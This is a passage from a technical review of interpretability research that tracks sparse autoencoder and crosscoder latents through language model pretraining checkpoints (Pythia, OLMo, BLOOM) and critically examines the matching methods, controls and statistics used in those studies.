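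Two appendix experiments address the concern that SAE-Track produces continuity by construction. In one, Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on the final checkpoint and compared it with the SAE carried forward from earlier checkpoints. The two had similar reconstruction error, explained variance and numbers of active latents, but the carried-forward SAE converged much faster.

Those figures describe whole SAEs and don't measure whether individual latents agree. A more direct test would match the inherited SAE's latents to those of several fresh SAEs at the same checkpoint. If the inherited SAE matched the fresh ones about as well as they matched each other, inheritance would have done little to distort the dictionary. If it matched them much less well, some of its latents would probably be left over from earlier checkpoints.

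The other experiment ran SAE-Track backwards, starting with an SAE for the final checkpoint and working back towards the beginning of training. Xu and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that early latents used up the dictionary and left no room for later features. The progress curves and changes in decoder direction looked much the same as before, so the overall trends don't depend on starting from the untrained model. But each SAE still inherited its latents from the SAE at a neighbouring checkpoint, so the experiment can't show how much continuity would remain without inheritance.

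### Training afresh and matching by correlation

Stecher and colleagues avoid inheritance because it builds a latent's identity into the method. They study Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. The SAEs cover four layers, and each has 64 times as many latents as its layer has dimensions.

To link two successive checkpoints, they record every latent's activations on the same 20,000 tokens and compute the Pearson correlation between each latent at one checkpoint and each latent at the other. They use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents and accept pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. A latent is alive if it fires on at least 0.5% of the tokens. A live latent with no match at the previous checkpoint counts as born, and one with no match at the next checkpoint counts as dead. A chain of matches forms a lineage.

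This procedure can record a death even when nothing in the model has changed, for example if the new SAE splits a latent into so many parts that none of them reaches the cutoff. A latent that fires on 0.51% of tokens at one checkpoint and 0.49% at the next can also drop out of the count. One failed match breaks a lineage, even if the latent would match again at the following checkpoint.

The first check is therefore whether the SAEs were trained enough to be reproducible. Stecher and colleagues report 4,000 steps of 64 tokens each, or 256,000 tokens, but give the total as 128,000 in an appendix. With 32 of 49,152 latents active per token, each latent would fire only about 167 times on average during training, even at the larger total. SAE-Track's first SAE was trained on more than a thousand times as many tokens.

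In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data. They matched each SAE's latents to those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using a strict rule that took both encoders and decoders into account. Only 2% of latents matched after 5 million tokens, and 29% matched after 50 million. Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so a good reconstruction score doesn't mean that the latents are reproducible.

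The figures don't transfer directly to Stecher and colleagues' SAEs. Correlated firing is an easier standard to meet than agreement between weights, and latents that fire often tend to be the most reproducible. But their token budget was only about a twentieth of 5 million, so many of their rarer latents probably depend on the SAE's seed.

The 0.5% threshold removes most of those latents from the analysis. In the Pythia-160M SAEs, the average latent fires on about 0.065% of tokens, so a latent must fire nearly eight times as often as the average to count as alive. At the final checkpoint, 2,408 latents across the four layers pass, about 1.2% of the total. For comparison, the stable latents that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found in GPT-2 fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, just below the threshold. The recorded births and deaths therefore concern the most frequently active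 latents in each dictionary.

### Births, deaths and survival

Stecher and colleagues report that births are heavily concentrated in the first 1,000 steps. They count each birth once for every sampled token on which the new latent fires. The table lists these counts for Pythia-160M and the rates per training step calculated from them.

| Training steps | Comparisons | Birth events | Birth events per step |
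|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 1 | 1,288,000 | 1,288 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 | 154,000 | 17 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 4 | 91,000 | 0.7 |

Some of this decline would occur even if the model never changed. If each comparison between two SAEs produced the same number of false births, however far apart the checkpoints were, the rate per step would fall by a factor of nine from the first row to the second, because the second interval is nine times as long, and then by a further factor of nearly four. The observed drops are about 75-fold and 25-fold, so such noise can't explain most of the decline.

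The method of counting also exaggerates the early rate. A new latent that fires on 5% of the sampled tokens adds 1,000 events, while one that only just counts as alive adds 100, and there were more broad latents at step 1,000 than at any later checkpoint. The first comparison is with an untrained model, and SAEs on untrained models match poorly even with each other. A burst of change in the first 1,000 steps is very plausible, but the study has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so we can't tell from it when the change slowed down.

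Latents that fired on many tokens were much more likely to survive. Stecher and colleagues ranked the live latents at step 1,000 by the entropy of their firing patterns, which is higher for latents that fire more widely. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the top quarter had a lineage that lasted until the final checkpoint, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

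A lineage needs five successful matches to last, so these gaps are less extreme per match. If each match were equally likely to succeed, 43% survival would mean a success rate of about 84% per match, and 0.6% would mean about 36%. The SAE's seed alone could plausibly make narrow latents fail that often. Narrow latents are also closer to the 0.5% threshold, so a small drop in firing is more likely to end their lineage. Determining how many of their features really disappeared from the model would require matching several SAEs at the same checkpoint.

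An example from Pythia-160M shows how misleading the counts can be. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of live latents in layer 11 fell from 612 to 39. The model itself had changed, since measurements that use no SAE show the effective dimensionality of the layer's activations falling from 84 to 28. But the SAE was also failing, and by the final checkpoint, replacing the layer's activations with their reconstructions hurt the model more than replacing them with their average did.

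Stecher and colleagues trained another SAE on that layer with ten times as many tokens and found 38 live latents instead of 37. More training didn't restore the missing latents, though even this SAE saw only 1.28 million tokens. The model's overall loss kept improving over the same period, so it probably hadn't lost hundreds of useful features. The activations had changed into a form that this kind of SAE couldn't represent.

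### Persistent latents

Some lineages were both broad and long-lived. Stecher and colleagues call them "persistent carriers" and define them as lineages that are stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. At step 1,000, 73% of those in Pythia-160M and 59% of those in Pythia-410M were already present.

They cite as support for an early origin that stricter definitions raise the first percentage. In Pythia-160M, 86% of the 43 latents that last for at least five checkpoints were present at step 1,000, as were 100% of the 37 that last for all six. The 100% is true by definition, since step 1,000 is the first of the six checkpoints. The trend adds no evidence beyond the original 37 of 51, because the numerator is the same 37 latents every time and only the denominator shrinks.

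The number 51 is also hard to reconcile with the survival figures. Pythia-160M had 3,198 live latents at step 1,000, so 43% of the top quarter is about 340 lineages, all of which should meet the definition. A table caption mentions two further criteria, a broad firing pattern and a decoder direction that moves steadily towards its final position, which could explain the smaller number. If the researchers did select for steady movement, that would affect what these latents can show about changes in direction.

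The researchers also tried to predict which latents would persist from their firing patterns at step 1,000. Given one future carrier and one other latent, the predictor ranked the carrier higher about four times out of five. Picking out the carriers is harder because they are rare. Only 4 of the 37 latents it ranked highest in Pythia-160M were carriers, though that is about nine times the rate expected by chance.

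To check whether the SAE's random starting weights affected the result, Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with different ones, three more times for Pythia-160M and twice for Pythia-410M. The number of carriers varied by at most 12%. Similar counts don't establish that the runs found the same latents, because two sets of about 50 could have none in common. Matching the carriers across runs would show whether they are the same.

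### Removing the persistent latents

To test whether the carriers matter to the model, Stecher and colleagues removed them all at once from the four layers. They measured, in nats, how much this raised cross-entropy, the model's average prediction loss, beyond the increase already caused by using SAE reconstructions. An increase of 0.9 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 2.5 times less probability on average.

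They compared the carriers with two groups of similar size: broad latents whose lineages were stable in fewer than four checkpoints, and latents whose firing patterns didn't contain those of any narrower latent. The table gives the increase in loss for each group, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
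| Broad, not persistent | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Containing no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

For Pythia-160M, the intervals for the two broad groups overlap widely. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, especially since both tests used the same 32 pieces of text. An interval for the difference between the groups would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give one. It reports that removing carriers harms performance about 91 times as much as removing the third group, but this ratio means little because the harm from removing the third group can't be distinguished from zero.

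The evidence is stronger for Pythia-410M. The carriers' interval is well above the other two, and the gap between the broad groups appeared in every repeated run. But the order of the control groups reverses. Removing latents that contain no others now harms performance more than removing the broad controls, even though the researchers had included the former as a baseline with almost no effect. Being broad therefore doesn't consistently make a latent important, and the controls may differ in ways that the matching didn't capture.

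A further test on Pythia-160M narrows down which carriers are responsible. Stecher and colleagues used a language model to label the 51 carriers and rate its confidence in each label. Removing the 19 carriers with low-confidence labels increased the loss by 0.91 nats (interval 0.06 to 2.55), while removing the other 32 increased it by 0.001 nats (interval −0.31 to 0.17). The 19 include latents for fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters and for the symbol that replaces unreadable text.

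When the latents for such fragments are excluded, removing the remaining 32 together has no measurable effect. Stecher and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their argument that the result holds without the fragment latents. The experiment suggests that a small group of hard-to-interpret latents is important to the model's predictions, but it gives much less reason to think that persistence makes a readable latent important.

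### Firing patterns settle before directions

The two studies agree most clearly on the order in which a latent's properties settle. In Stecher and colleagues' lineages, the carriers' firing patterns at step 1,000 already correlate strongly with their final ones, but their decoder directions are almost unrelated to the final directions and approach them over the rest of training. Xu and colleagues also found that decoder directions kept moving after a latent's meaning had stabilized, and settled only late in training.

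The agreement is useful because the methods have opposite biases. Correlation matching selects pairs with similar firing patterns, regardless of their directions, so it makes firing look stable. SAE-Track starts each latent from its previous direction, which should make directions look stable, yet they still drift. If the result came only from the matching rule, there would be no reason to expect SAE-Track to reproduce it.

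However, neither study shows that the drift is specific to individual features. The whole activation space might have rotated instead. Suppose that further training turned every activation vector by 60° without changing the model's behavior. Each latent's encoder and decoder could rotate with the activations, so every firing pattern would stay the same. But every decoder direction would have a cosine of only 0.5 with its earlier version, and at a cutoff of 0.7 the entire dictionary would seem to have been replaced.

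Researchers could test this by fitting a single rotation from the earlier activations to the later ones and applying it to the old decoder directions before comparing them with the new ones. If the cosines rose close to 1, it would mean that the coordinates had rotated while the latents kept their positions relative to one another. Neither study reports this test.

SAE training can also cause drift. In SAE-Track, each copy trains on millions of additional tokens, which could move its decoder directions even if the language model did not change. Continuing to train the SAE on a single checkpoint for the same number of tokens would measure this effect. The equivalent control for Stecher and colleagues is the decoder cosine between firing-matched latents from two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same checkpoint.

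Stecher and colleagues tested whether the change in direction matters by replacing the decoder directions of the carriers at the final checkpoint with those from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the carriers did. Replacing the encoder rows instead raised the loss by 0.58 and 0.44. The old directions don't work in the final model, but that would also be true if the whole space had rotated. Directions from another SAE trained on the final checkpoint might also raise the loss, but the researchers didn't try this.

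Whether a latent appears to persist through training can therefore depend on the measure. The same latent can be traced from step 1,000 by correlated firing but not by decoder cosine. An engineer who monitors prompts for base64 mainly needs the firing pattern to stay the same. If she wants to steer the model with the latent, an old direction may no longer work, even if the latent still fires on the same text.

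### Comparing whole dictionaries

Some questions about training don't require following individual latents. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) studied when models trained on English and Japanese begin to represent the two languages together. They trained a new SAE for each checkpoint and layer, each with 32,768 latents and trained on 100 million tokens, and compared the makeup of the dictionaries.

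For each latent, they collected the tokens that activated it to more than 70% of its maximum. They classed the latent as English or Japanese if more than 90% of those tokens came from text in that language, and as mixed otherwise. A mixed latent might represent a meaning shared by both languages, or it might respond to unrelated words. To tell these apart, they grouped tokens with similar embeddings and calculated

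$$R = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{semantic}}}{H_{\text{token}}},$$

where $H_{\text{token}}$ is the entropy of the latent's tokens and $H_{\text{semantic}}$ is the entropy of the groups. In their example, a latent fires on "dog" 50% of the time, "cat" 40% and "hat" 10%. With "dog" and "cat" in one group, the two entropies are 0.41 and 0.14, so $R$ is about 0.66. A latent that fires on only one token gets a score of 1.

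In layer 14 of a model with 3.7 billion parameters, most latents early in training were mixed and had low scores. Between about 400 million and 4 billion training tokens, the share of mixed latents fell sharply and the scores rose. One latent from this stage fires on "give", "gave" and "given", and another fires on the Japanese names of countries. After that, the share of mixed latents rose again while the scores stayed high. One later latent fires on both "assign" and the Japanese word for it. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and in larger models.

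*How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, compared six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The researchers read 100 latents at each checkpoint and found that token-level latents became common first, followed by concept-level ones, which broadly agrees with SAE-Track. But many of their earliest latents had no clear pattern, whereas Xu and colleagues found token-level latents even in an untrained model. This may be because Xu and colleagues' main example is from layer 4, while the bilingual study looked at layer 12, where word identity is probably less dominant before training.

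Comparing totals across checkpoints avoids false births and deaths because it doesn't require matching individual latents. Changing the seed may replace many latents but leave the share of English ones about the same. Training a second SAE with a different seed at a few checkpoints would be an easy way to check this.

However, totals can't show how the change happened. An English latent might have gradually started to fire on Japanese words as well, an English and a Japanese latent might have merged, or a bilingual latent might have formed separately while the older ones disappeared. Any of these would raise the share of mixed latents.

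### Detecting splits and merges

None of these studies counts splits or merges during training, though some of their categories sound similar. In SAE-Track, grouping means that one noisy latent becomes coherent, which doesn't require two latents to combine. Stecher and colleagues count "abstraction" and "differentiation", but these mostly describe a single matched latent that broadens or narrows, so that its firing pattern contains those of more or fewer other latents. One-to-one matching can't record a split.

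Suppose an English latent for "assign" and its Japanese counterpart merge, with 70% of the combined latent's activation energy on English text and 30% on Japanese. As with a split, the firing similarities are the square roots of these shares, 0.84 for the English latent and 0.55 for the Japanese one. Both exceed Stecher and colleagues' cutoff of 0.5, but only one of the two latents can be matched to the combined one. The English latent would appear to survive and broaden, and the Japanese one to die.

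The table shows how the two methods would probably record this and other changes.

| What happens | SAE-Track | Fresh SAEs, one-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|
| One feature is replaced by an unrelated one | One latent shifts | A death and a birth |
| Two features merge | One latent broadens, and the other shifts or falls silent | A survival with broadening, and a death |
| One feature splits in two | One latent narrows, and another shifts or groups | A survival with narrowing, and a birth |
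| Only the SAE's division changes | Usually nothing, since the old division carries over | Deaths and births |

In the untrained model, one SAE-Track latent fires on the word "firm" in both of its main senses, as in "hold firm" and "oil firm". By the final checkpoint, its strongest examples all refer to companies. Xu and colleagues describe this as the latent keeping only the most prominent meaning. The latent could also be one half of a split, but showing that would require finding another latent that had taken over the "hold firm" sense.

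The first step would be to look for that second latent and check whether the sum of the two latents' activations at the final checkpoint follows the original latent's firing pattern.

The next step is to rule out the SAE as the cause of the split. Researchers would train several SAEs with different seeds at each checkpoint and check that nearly all the early ones have a single latent for "firm" and nearly all the later ones have two. They would also check that a wider SAE on the early checkpoint doesn't already separate the two senses.

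As a further check, researchers could use a fixed set of sentences to measure how far apart the model's activations for the two senses of "firm" are at each checkpoint, much as the progress measure does for a single group of tokens. If the split is real, the two groups should move apart during training. If they are equally far apart at both checkpoints, the change was probably in the SAE.

The same procedure works in reverse for merges, and the bilingual models would be a good place to try it. Researchers could take English and Japanese latents with the same meaning from the middle of training and check whether a single later latent follows their summed activations. They could also measure whether the model's activations for the two words move closer together. These tests would distinguish real merges from bilingual latents that formed independently, which can't be done from the shares of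 mixed latents.

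## Shared dictionaries across training checkpoints

Researchers can avoid matching latents after training by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. The usual tool is a crosscoder, an SAE variant that shares one set of latents across several sources of activations but has separate weights for each source. Latent 500, for example, is then the same latent at every checkpoint. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note, introduced the method using layers of one model or of different models as the sources.

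### How a crosscoder works

Researchers first run the same text through every checkpoint. For a given token, checkpoint $t$ produces an activation vector $a^{t}$. The crosscoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{t} W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\,a^{t} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{t} = W_{\text{dec}}^{t}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}^{t}.$$

Each checkpoint has its own encoder, which gives one number per latent. The crosscoder adds these numbers across checkpoints, so each latent ends up with a single activation value $f_i$. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which turns the shared activations into a reconstruction for that checkpoint. Writing $d_i^{t}$ for latent $i$'s decoder vector at checkpoint $t$, the loss is

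$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t}\lVert a^{t}-\hat{a}^{t}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{t}\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i^{t}\rVert.$$

Decoder vectors can vary in length here, and the second term pushes a latent's decoder vector towards zero at any checkpoint where the latent doesn't help reconstruction. The relative decoder norm uses this to compare two checkpoints:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{2}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{1}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{2}\rVert}.$$

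Suppose a latent's decoder norms are 0.2 at the first checkpoint and 0.8 at the second. When its activation is 5, it adds a vector of length 1 to the first reconstruction and one of length 4 to the second. Its relative norm is $0.8/(0.2+0.8) = 0.8$, so it belongs mostly to the second checkpoint. A value near 0 would mean it belongs almost entirely to the first checkpoint, and 0.5 would mean it is equally strong in both.

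Only the ratio is meaningful, because doubling a latent's activations and halving both its decoder vectors leaves the loss unchanged. The ratio also depends on the overall scale of the activations. If every activation vector were four times as long at the second checkpoint, a latent whose role hadn't changed would also score 0.8. Normalizing each checkpoint's activations separately before training, as Lindsey and colleagues did with layers, avoids this.

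Because the penalty sums the decoder norms, sharing a latent between checkpoints does not reduce it. A latent with norm 1 at two checkpoints adds as much to the penalty as two latents that each have norm 1 at one checkpoint. If the loss instead treated the two decoder vectors as one long vector, the shared latent would add $\sqrt2$ instead of 2, which would favour sharing. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments and suggest the alternative only where source-specific latents are unimportant. Even with the sum, a limited dictionary size encourages sharing, since each shared latent leaves another free to represent something else.

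### One firing pattern for every checkpoint

Lindsey and colleagues state the assumption behind crosscoders, that a feature is the same across checkpoints if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. Rotating the whole activation space lowers decoder cosines but needn't change a latent's relative norm, because the later decoder can rotate too.

The drawback is that the method assumes a feature fires on the same inputs at every checkpoint, so it can't test whether this is true. Suppose a model has a feature that fires on all base64 text at the first checkpoint, but only on half of it at the second. If one latent fires equally on both halves, its best decoder norm at the second checkpoint is half its norm at the first, midway between full strength for one half and zero for the other. The feature would seem to have weakened on all base64 text, when it had actually stopped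 firing on half of it.

If the dictionary has spare latents, the loss favours splitting the feature between two of them. One fires on the first half of the text, with decoder norms of 1 and 1, and the other fires on the second half, with norms of 1 and 0. The average penalty stays the same, and the reconstruction is exact. A researcher would see one latent that persists unchanged and another that disappears, and could not tell from the decoder norms that the two had been a single feature.

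A relative norm near 0 or 1 is also weak evidence that a latent belongs to only one source, and such latents are often hard to interpret, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*.

### Which latents matter for a task

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses crosscoders to study how language models learn subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "the octopi". It compares checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion parameters.

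To choose the checkpoints, they plotted each model's accuracy on agreement tests and the similarity of its middle-layer activations between checkpoints, then looked for large changes. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. For Pythia, they picked the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64, 500, 2,000 and 143,000. The four OLMo checkpoints run from 2 billion to 3 trillion tokens, and the BLOOM checkpoints from 550 million to 341 billion. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints. This design cannot detect a feature that forms and disappears between two chosen checkpoints.

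Decoder norms cover everything a latent contributes, whether or not it affects agreement. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured each latent's effect on the task. For a prompt $x$ with one correct and one wrong next token, let

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong}\mid x) - \log p(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

A latent's indirect effect, $\mathrm{IE}$, is the increase in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. A positive value means that the latent helped the model choose correctly. Running the model again for every latent would be slow, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between zero and the actual activation. The relative indirect effect then compares two checkpoints:

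$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{2}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{1}| + |\mathrm{IE}_i^{2}|}.$$

With three checkpoints, each gets its own share, and the shares add up to 1.

The relative indirect effect can point to a different checkpoint than the relative norm. If the latent with norms of 0.2 and 0.8 has indirect effects of 0.6 and 0.2, its relative indirect effect is 0.25. It contributes more to the activations at the second checkpoint but has a larger effect on agreement at the first.

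Taking absolute values also discards the sign. A latent with effects of +0.4 and −0.4 scores 0.5 and counts as shared, even though it helps at one checkpoint and hurts at the other. Because the researchers set average effects below 0.1 to zero, a latent with effects of 0.11 and 0.09 would appear to matter at only one checkpoint.

The table gives some of the latents they labelled, with the share of the effect at each of the three checkpoints.

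| Model and training tokens | What activates the latent | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: 1B, 4B, 286B | The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53, 0.33, 0.15 |
| Pythia: 1B, 4B, 286B | Multi-word nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| Pythia: 1B, 4B, 286B | Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00, 0.18, 0.82 |
| OLMo: 4B, 33B, 3T | Plural nouns after words such as "most" | 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 |
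| BLOOM: 6B, 55B, 341B | Main verbs in English | 0.78, 0.14, 0.07 |
| BLOOM: 6B, 55B, 341B | Relative pronouns in several languages | 0.35, 0.32, 0.32 |

The "-ans" latent fades, the latent for nouns formed from verbs appears late, and the one for relative pronouns persists. In Pythia, latents for grammatical classes tended to replace latents for particular words and endings, and this continued after accuracy had levelled off. A latent that disappears from this table no longer affects agreement, but it may still be active and useful for something else.

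In BLOOM, the researchers describe separate latents for single languages merging into multilingual ones. They compared the ten most important latents for each language and found more overlap at 341 billion tokens than at 6 billion, especially among languages in Latin script. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap dipped slightly in between. Most of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from latents for punctuation and brackets.

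However, a crosscoder can't show a merger directly. Each latent has one activation for all three checkpoints, so an English latent can't start firing on French partway through training. A merger would have to appear as English and French latents fading while a bilingual one grows, but the same pattern would appear if the bilingual latent had formed independently. Because the checkpoints share each activation, a label such as "relative pronouns in several languages" describes the combined activation and doesn't establish that the model already grouped those words at 6 billion tokens.

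To check the relative indirect effect, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important latents for each English agreement task, one at a time. They computed how much more each removal changed the answer at the later checkpoint than at the earlier one, and correlated this ratio with the relative indirect effect and the relative decoder norm. The average rank correlation for the relative indirect effect was 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 for the relative decoder norm. The gap was widest between Pythia's two earliest checkpoints, at 0.96 against 0.71. Between OLMo's checkpoints at 4 and 33 billion tokens, the relative decoder norm had a slightly higher correlation.

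These results support the gradient estimates, but they aren't independent evidence that the latents are real features of the model, because the relative indirect effect is designed to approximate the effect of removing a latent, which is what the test measures. The researchers also chose the ten latents by their estimated effects.

Reconstruction quality also varied across checkpoints. In the Pythia triplet, replacing the middle layer's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. An increase of 0.54 nats means that the probability the model assigns to the correct token falls by a factor of about 1.7 on average. The researchers attribute the small early increases to the high loss those checkpoints already had. But the crosscoder misses much of what the final model uses, which may include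 some late features.

### Following latents through 32 checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, traced much finer changes by training each crosscoder on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. They used only a subset because memory and compute requirements grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. They chose all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. They studied layer 6 of Pythia-160M with up to 98,304 latents and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B with 32,768.

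Their version partly relaxes the shared firing pattern. According to *Learning to Read Out*, which adopts the same rule, a latent is active at a checkpoint only if its activation times its decoder norm there exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the latent with norms of 0.2 and 0.8 needs an activation above 2 at the first checkpoint and above 0.5 at the second. It can therefore fire on more inputs as its norm grows. But the inputs that activate it at one checkpoint always include, or are included in, those at another, so it still can't move from one group of inputs to a different one.

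Ge and colleagues tracked each latent's decoder norm over training and found two main patterns. Initialization latents exist in the untrained model. Their norms drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then slowly decay. Emergent latents mostly begin to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and others gradually, and peak at various later points. Once formed, most last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) are from step 1,000 or later, so a latent that first appears at step 1,000 and lasts that long must persist almost to the end.

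This is far more persistence than Stecher and colleagues found by matching separately trained SAEs, where a different random seed can be enough to end a lineage. A crosscoder is instead biased toward persistent features, because its loss sums the errors from all 32 checkpoints. A latent useful at 20 checkpoints reduces that loss much more than one useful at two, so a crosscoder with a limited number of latents will tend to leave out short-lived features.

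More complex latents tended to peak later. A language model rated the complexity of 100 emergent latents from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated with peak time at 0.31, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Classifying latents with simple rules showed a clearer order in Pythia-6.9B. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Most induction latents, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

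Ge and colleagues also report that the decoder directions of emergent latents before step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular to those after it, and that later changes are more gradual. However, the decoder vectors of these latents are close to zero before step 1,000, so their directions have almost no effect on the reconstruction and may be little more than noise. The comparison would be more informative for initialization latents that are strong both before and after step 1,000. If those turned together, a further test could check whether the whole activation space had rotated.

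The researchers then used gradient-based effects, much as Bayazit and colleagues did, to connect latents to behavior. Removing a few tens of latents disrupted performance on simple tasks, and keeping only a similar number recovered it. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", latents for plural nouns became important first. Later, the largest contributor shifted among three latents that mark the intervening phrase or its end. A model can therefore keep an ability while the latents behind it change, so unchanged behavior is poor evidence that a latent has persisted.

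### Evidence for two learning phases

If few new latents form before step 1,000, something else must explain why the loss falls so quickly in that period. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which, and only then builds features in superposition.

To test this, they compared the model's predictions with token and token-pair frequencies in 10 million tokens of text. The differences shrank rapidly early in training, and the training loss approached the lowest values possible when predicting from those frequencies alone. This evidence is the stronger part of the case because it doesn't depend on the crosscoder.

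The other part measures how much of the activation space each latent has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i\cdot d_j)^2},$$

where $\hat d_i$ is the decoder vector scaled to length one. A latent perpendicular to all others has a value of 1, while two latents of equal length that point the same way have 0.5 each. In both models, the total over all latents fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia-160M it ended at about 70% of the number of dimensions. Ge and colleagues take this to mean that initialization latents get squeezed together to make room for emergent ones. The total would also fall if the activations themselves were temporarily confined to fewer directions, since the decoder vectors would then have to crowd into those directions.

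### A shared dictionary for weights

*Learning to Read Out* (October 2026) applies the same idea to the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The crosscoder takes each row as an input and tracks it across 32 checkpoints. This method needs no text and covers rare tokens as fully as common ones.

The table compares three ways to do this for Pythia-160M, all with 8,192 latents. Together, the separate SAEs are 32 times the size of one.

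| Dictionary | Parameters | Variance explained | Active latents per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE, trained on the final checkpoint | 12.6 million | 79% at that checkpoint | 1,088 |
| 32 separate SAEs | 403 million in total | 73–82% | 925–1,150 |
| One shared dictionary | 403 million | 78% | 204 |

The single SAE fails on early checkpoints. The shared dictionary covers all 32 checkpoints and gives each latent the same index in every one. It needs 32 times as many parameters as the single SAE because each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but it is no larger than the 32 separate SAEs combined.

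The main Pythia-160M dictionary is three times as wide and explains 92% of the variance. But its 1.21 billion parameters nearly match the total of about 1.24 billion numbers in the 32 matrices it describes, and the 92% was measured on the rows it was trained on, so a close fit alone is not very impressive. As a better test, the researchers left eight checkpoints out of training and reconstructed them by interpolating between the weights for neighbouring checkpoints. The 8,192-latent dictionary did nearly as well on these as on those it was trained on. But all eight came from step 10,000 or later, so the test doesn't cover the period of fastest change.

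The researchers combined six measures of change, such as turnover in decoder norms and rotation of decoder directions, and found that Pythia's unembedding reorganized most between about steps 512 and 1,600, again early in training. Of 21 dictionaries fitted to Pythia models, 20 gave the same window and the other gave the adjacent one, so the timing doesn't depend much on how the dictionary was trained. The timing also agrees with the turning point that Ge and colleagues found in activations. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but it didn't stand out clearly from chance.

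The histories of individual latents are less reliable than the timing. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of latents were strong early and then decayed. In a new dictionary fitted to the same model without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% followed this pattern. Restricting the original dictionary's curves to the later checkpoints still gave 25%, so the difference came from the fit, not from where the curves began. Ge and colleagues' split between initialization and emergent latents could also depend on the choice of checkpoints. Fitting a second crosscoder with a later start would test this.

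*Learning to Read Out* also tests whether the dictionary reflects a known change to the model. The researchers trained versions of a 31-million-parameter model in which the unembedding learned at a quarter of the normal rate, at the normal rate, or at four times that rate. The median latent peaked at steps 128, 64 and 32 respectively, in all three dictionaries fitted to each model. Each setting had only one training run, but this order is expected if decoder norms follow real changes in the weights.

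The same study points to a problem for measures based on a model's output. At step 512, a simple classifier using Pythia-6.9B's final hidden states could identify with almost perfect accuracy whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Pythia-1B had a similar gap. The hidden states contained the information, but the unembedding could not yet use it. Bayazit and colleagues' 1-billion-token checkpoint for Pythia-1B is from about the same step. A latent whose indirect effect first appears at 4 billion tokens may therefore have represented the same property earlier.

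## Applying a base model's autoencoder to its fine-tuned versions

A crosscoder must be trained on activations from every model it covers, but developers keep fine-tuning released models for new purposes, and training a new dictionary for each version takes a lot of compute. The alternative that takes the least compute is to apply the original model's SAE, unchanged, to the fine-tuned one. Each latent then keeps its number, encoder row and decoder direction, so no matching is needed. Its meaning may still change, because fine-tuning changes the activations it receives.

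### The transfer test

To test transfer, researchers freeze the SAE, run text through the fine-tuned model and feed the resulting activations to the SAE. They then measure the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

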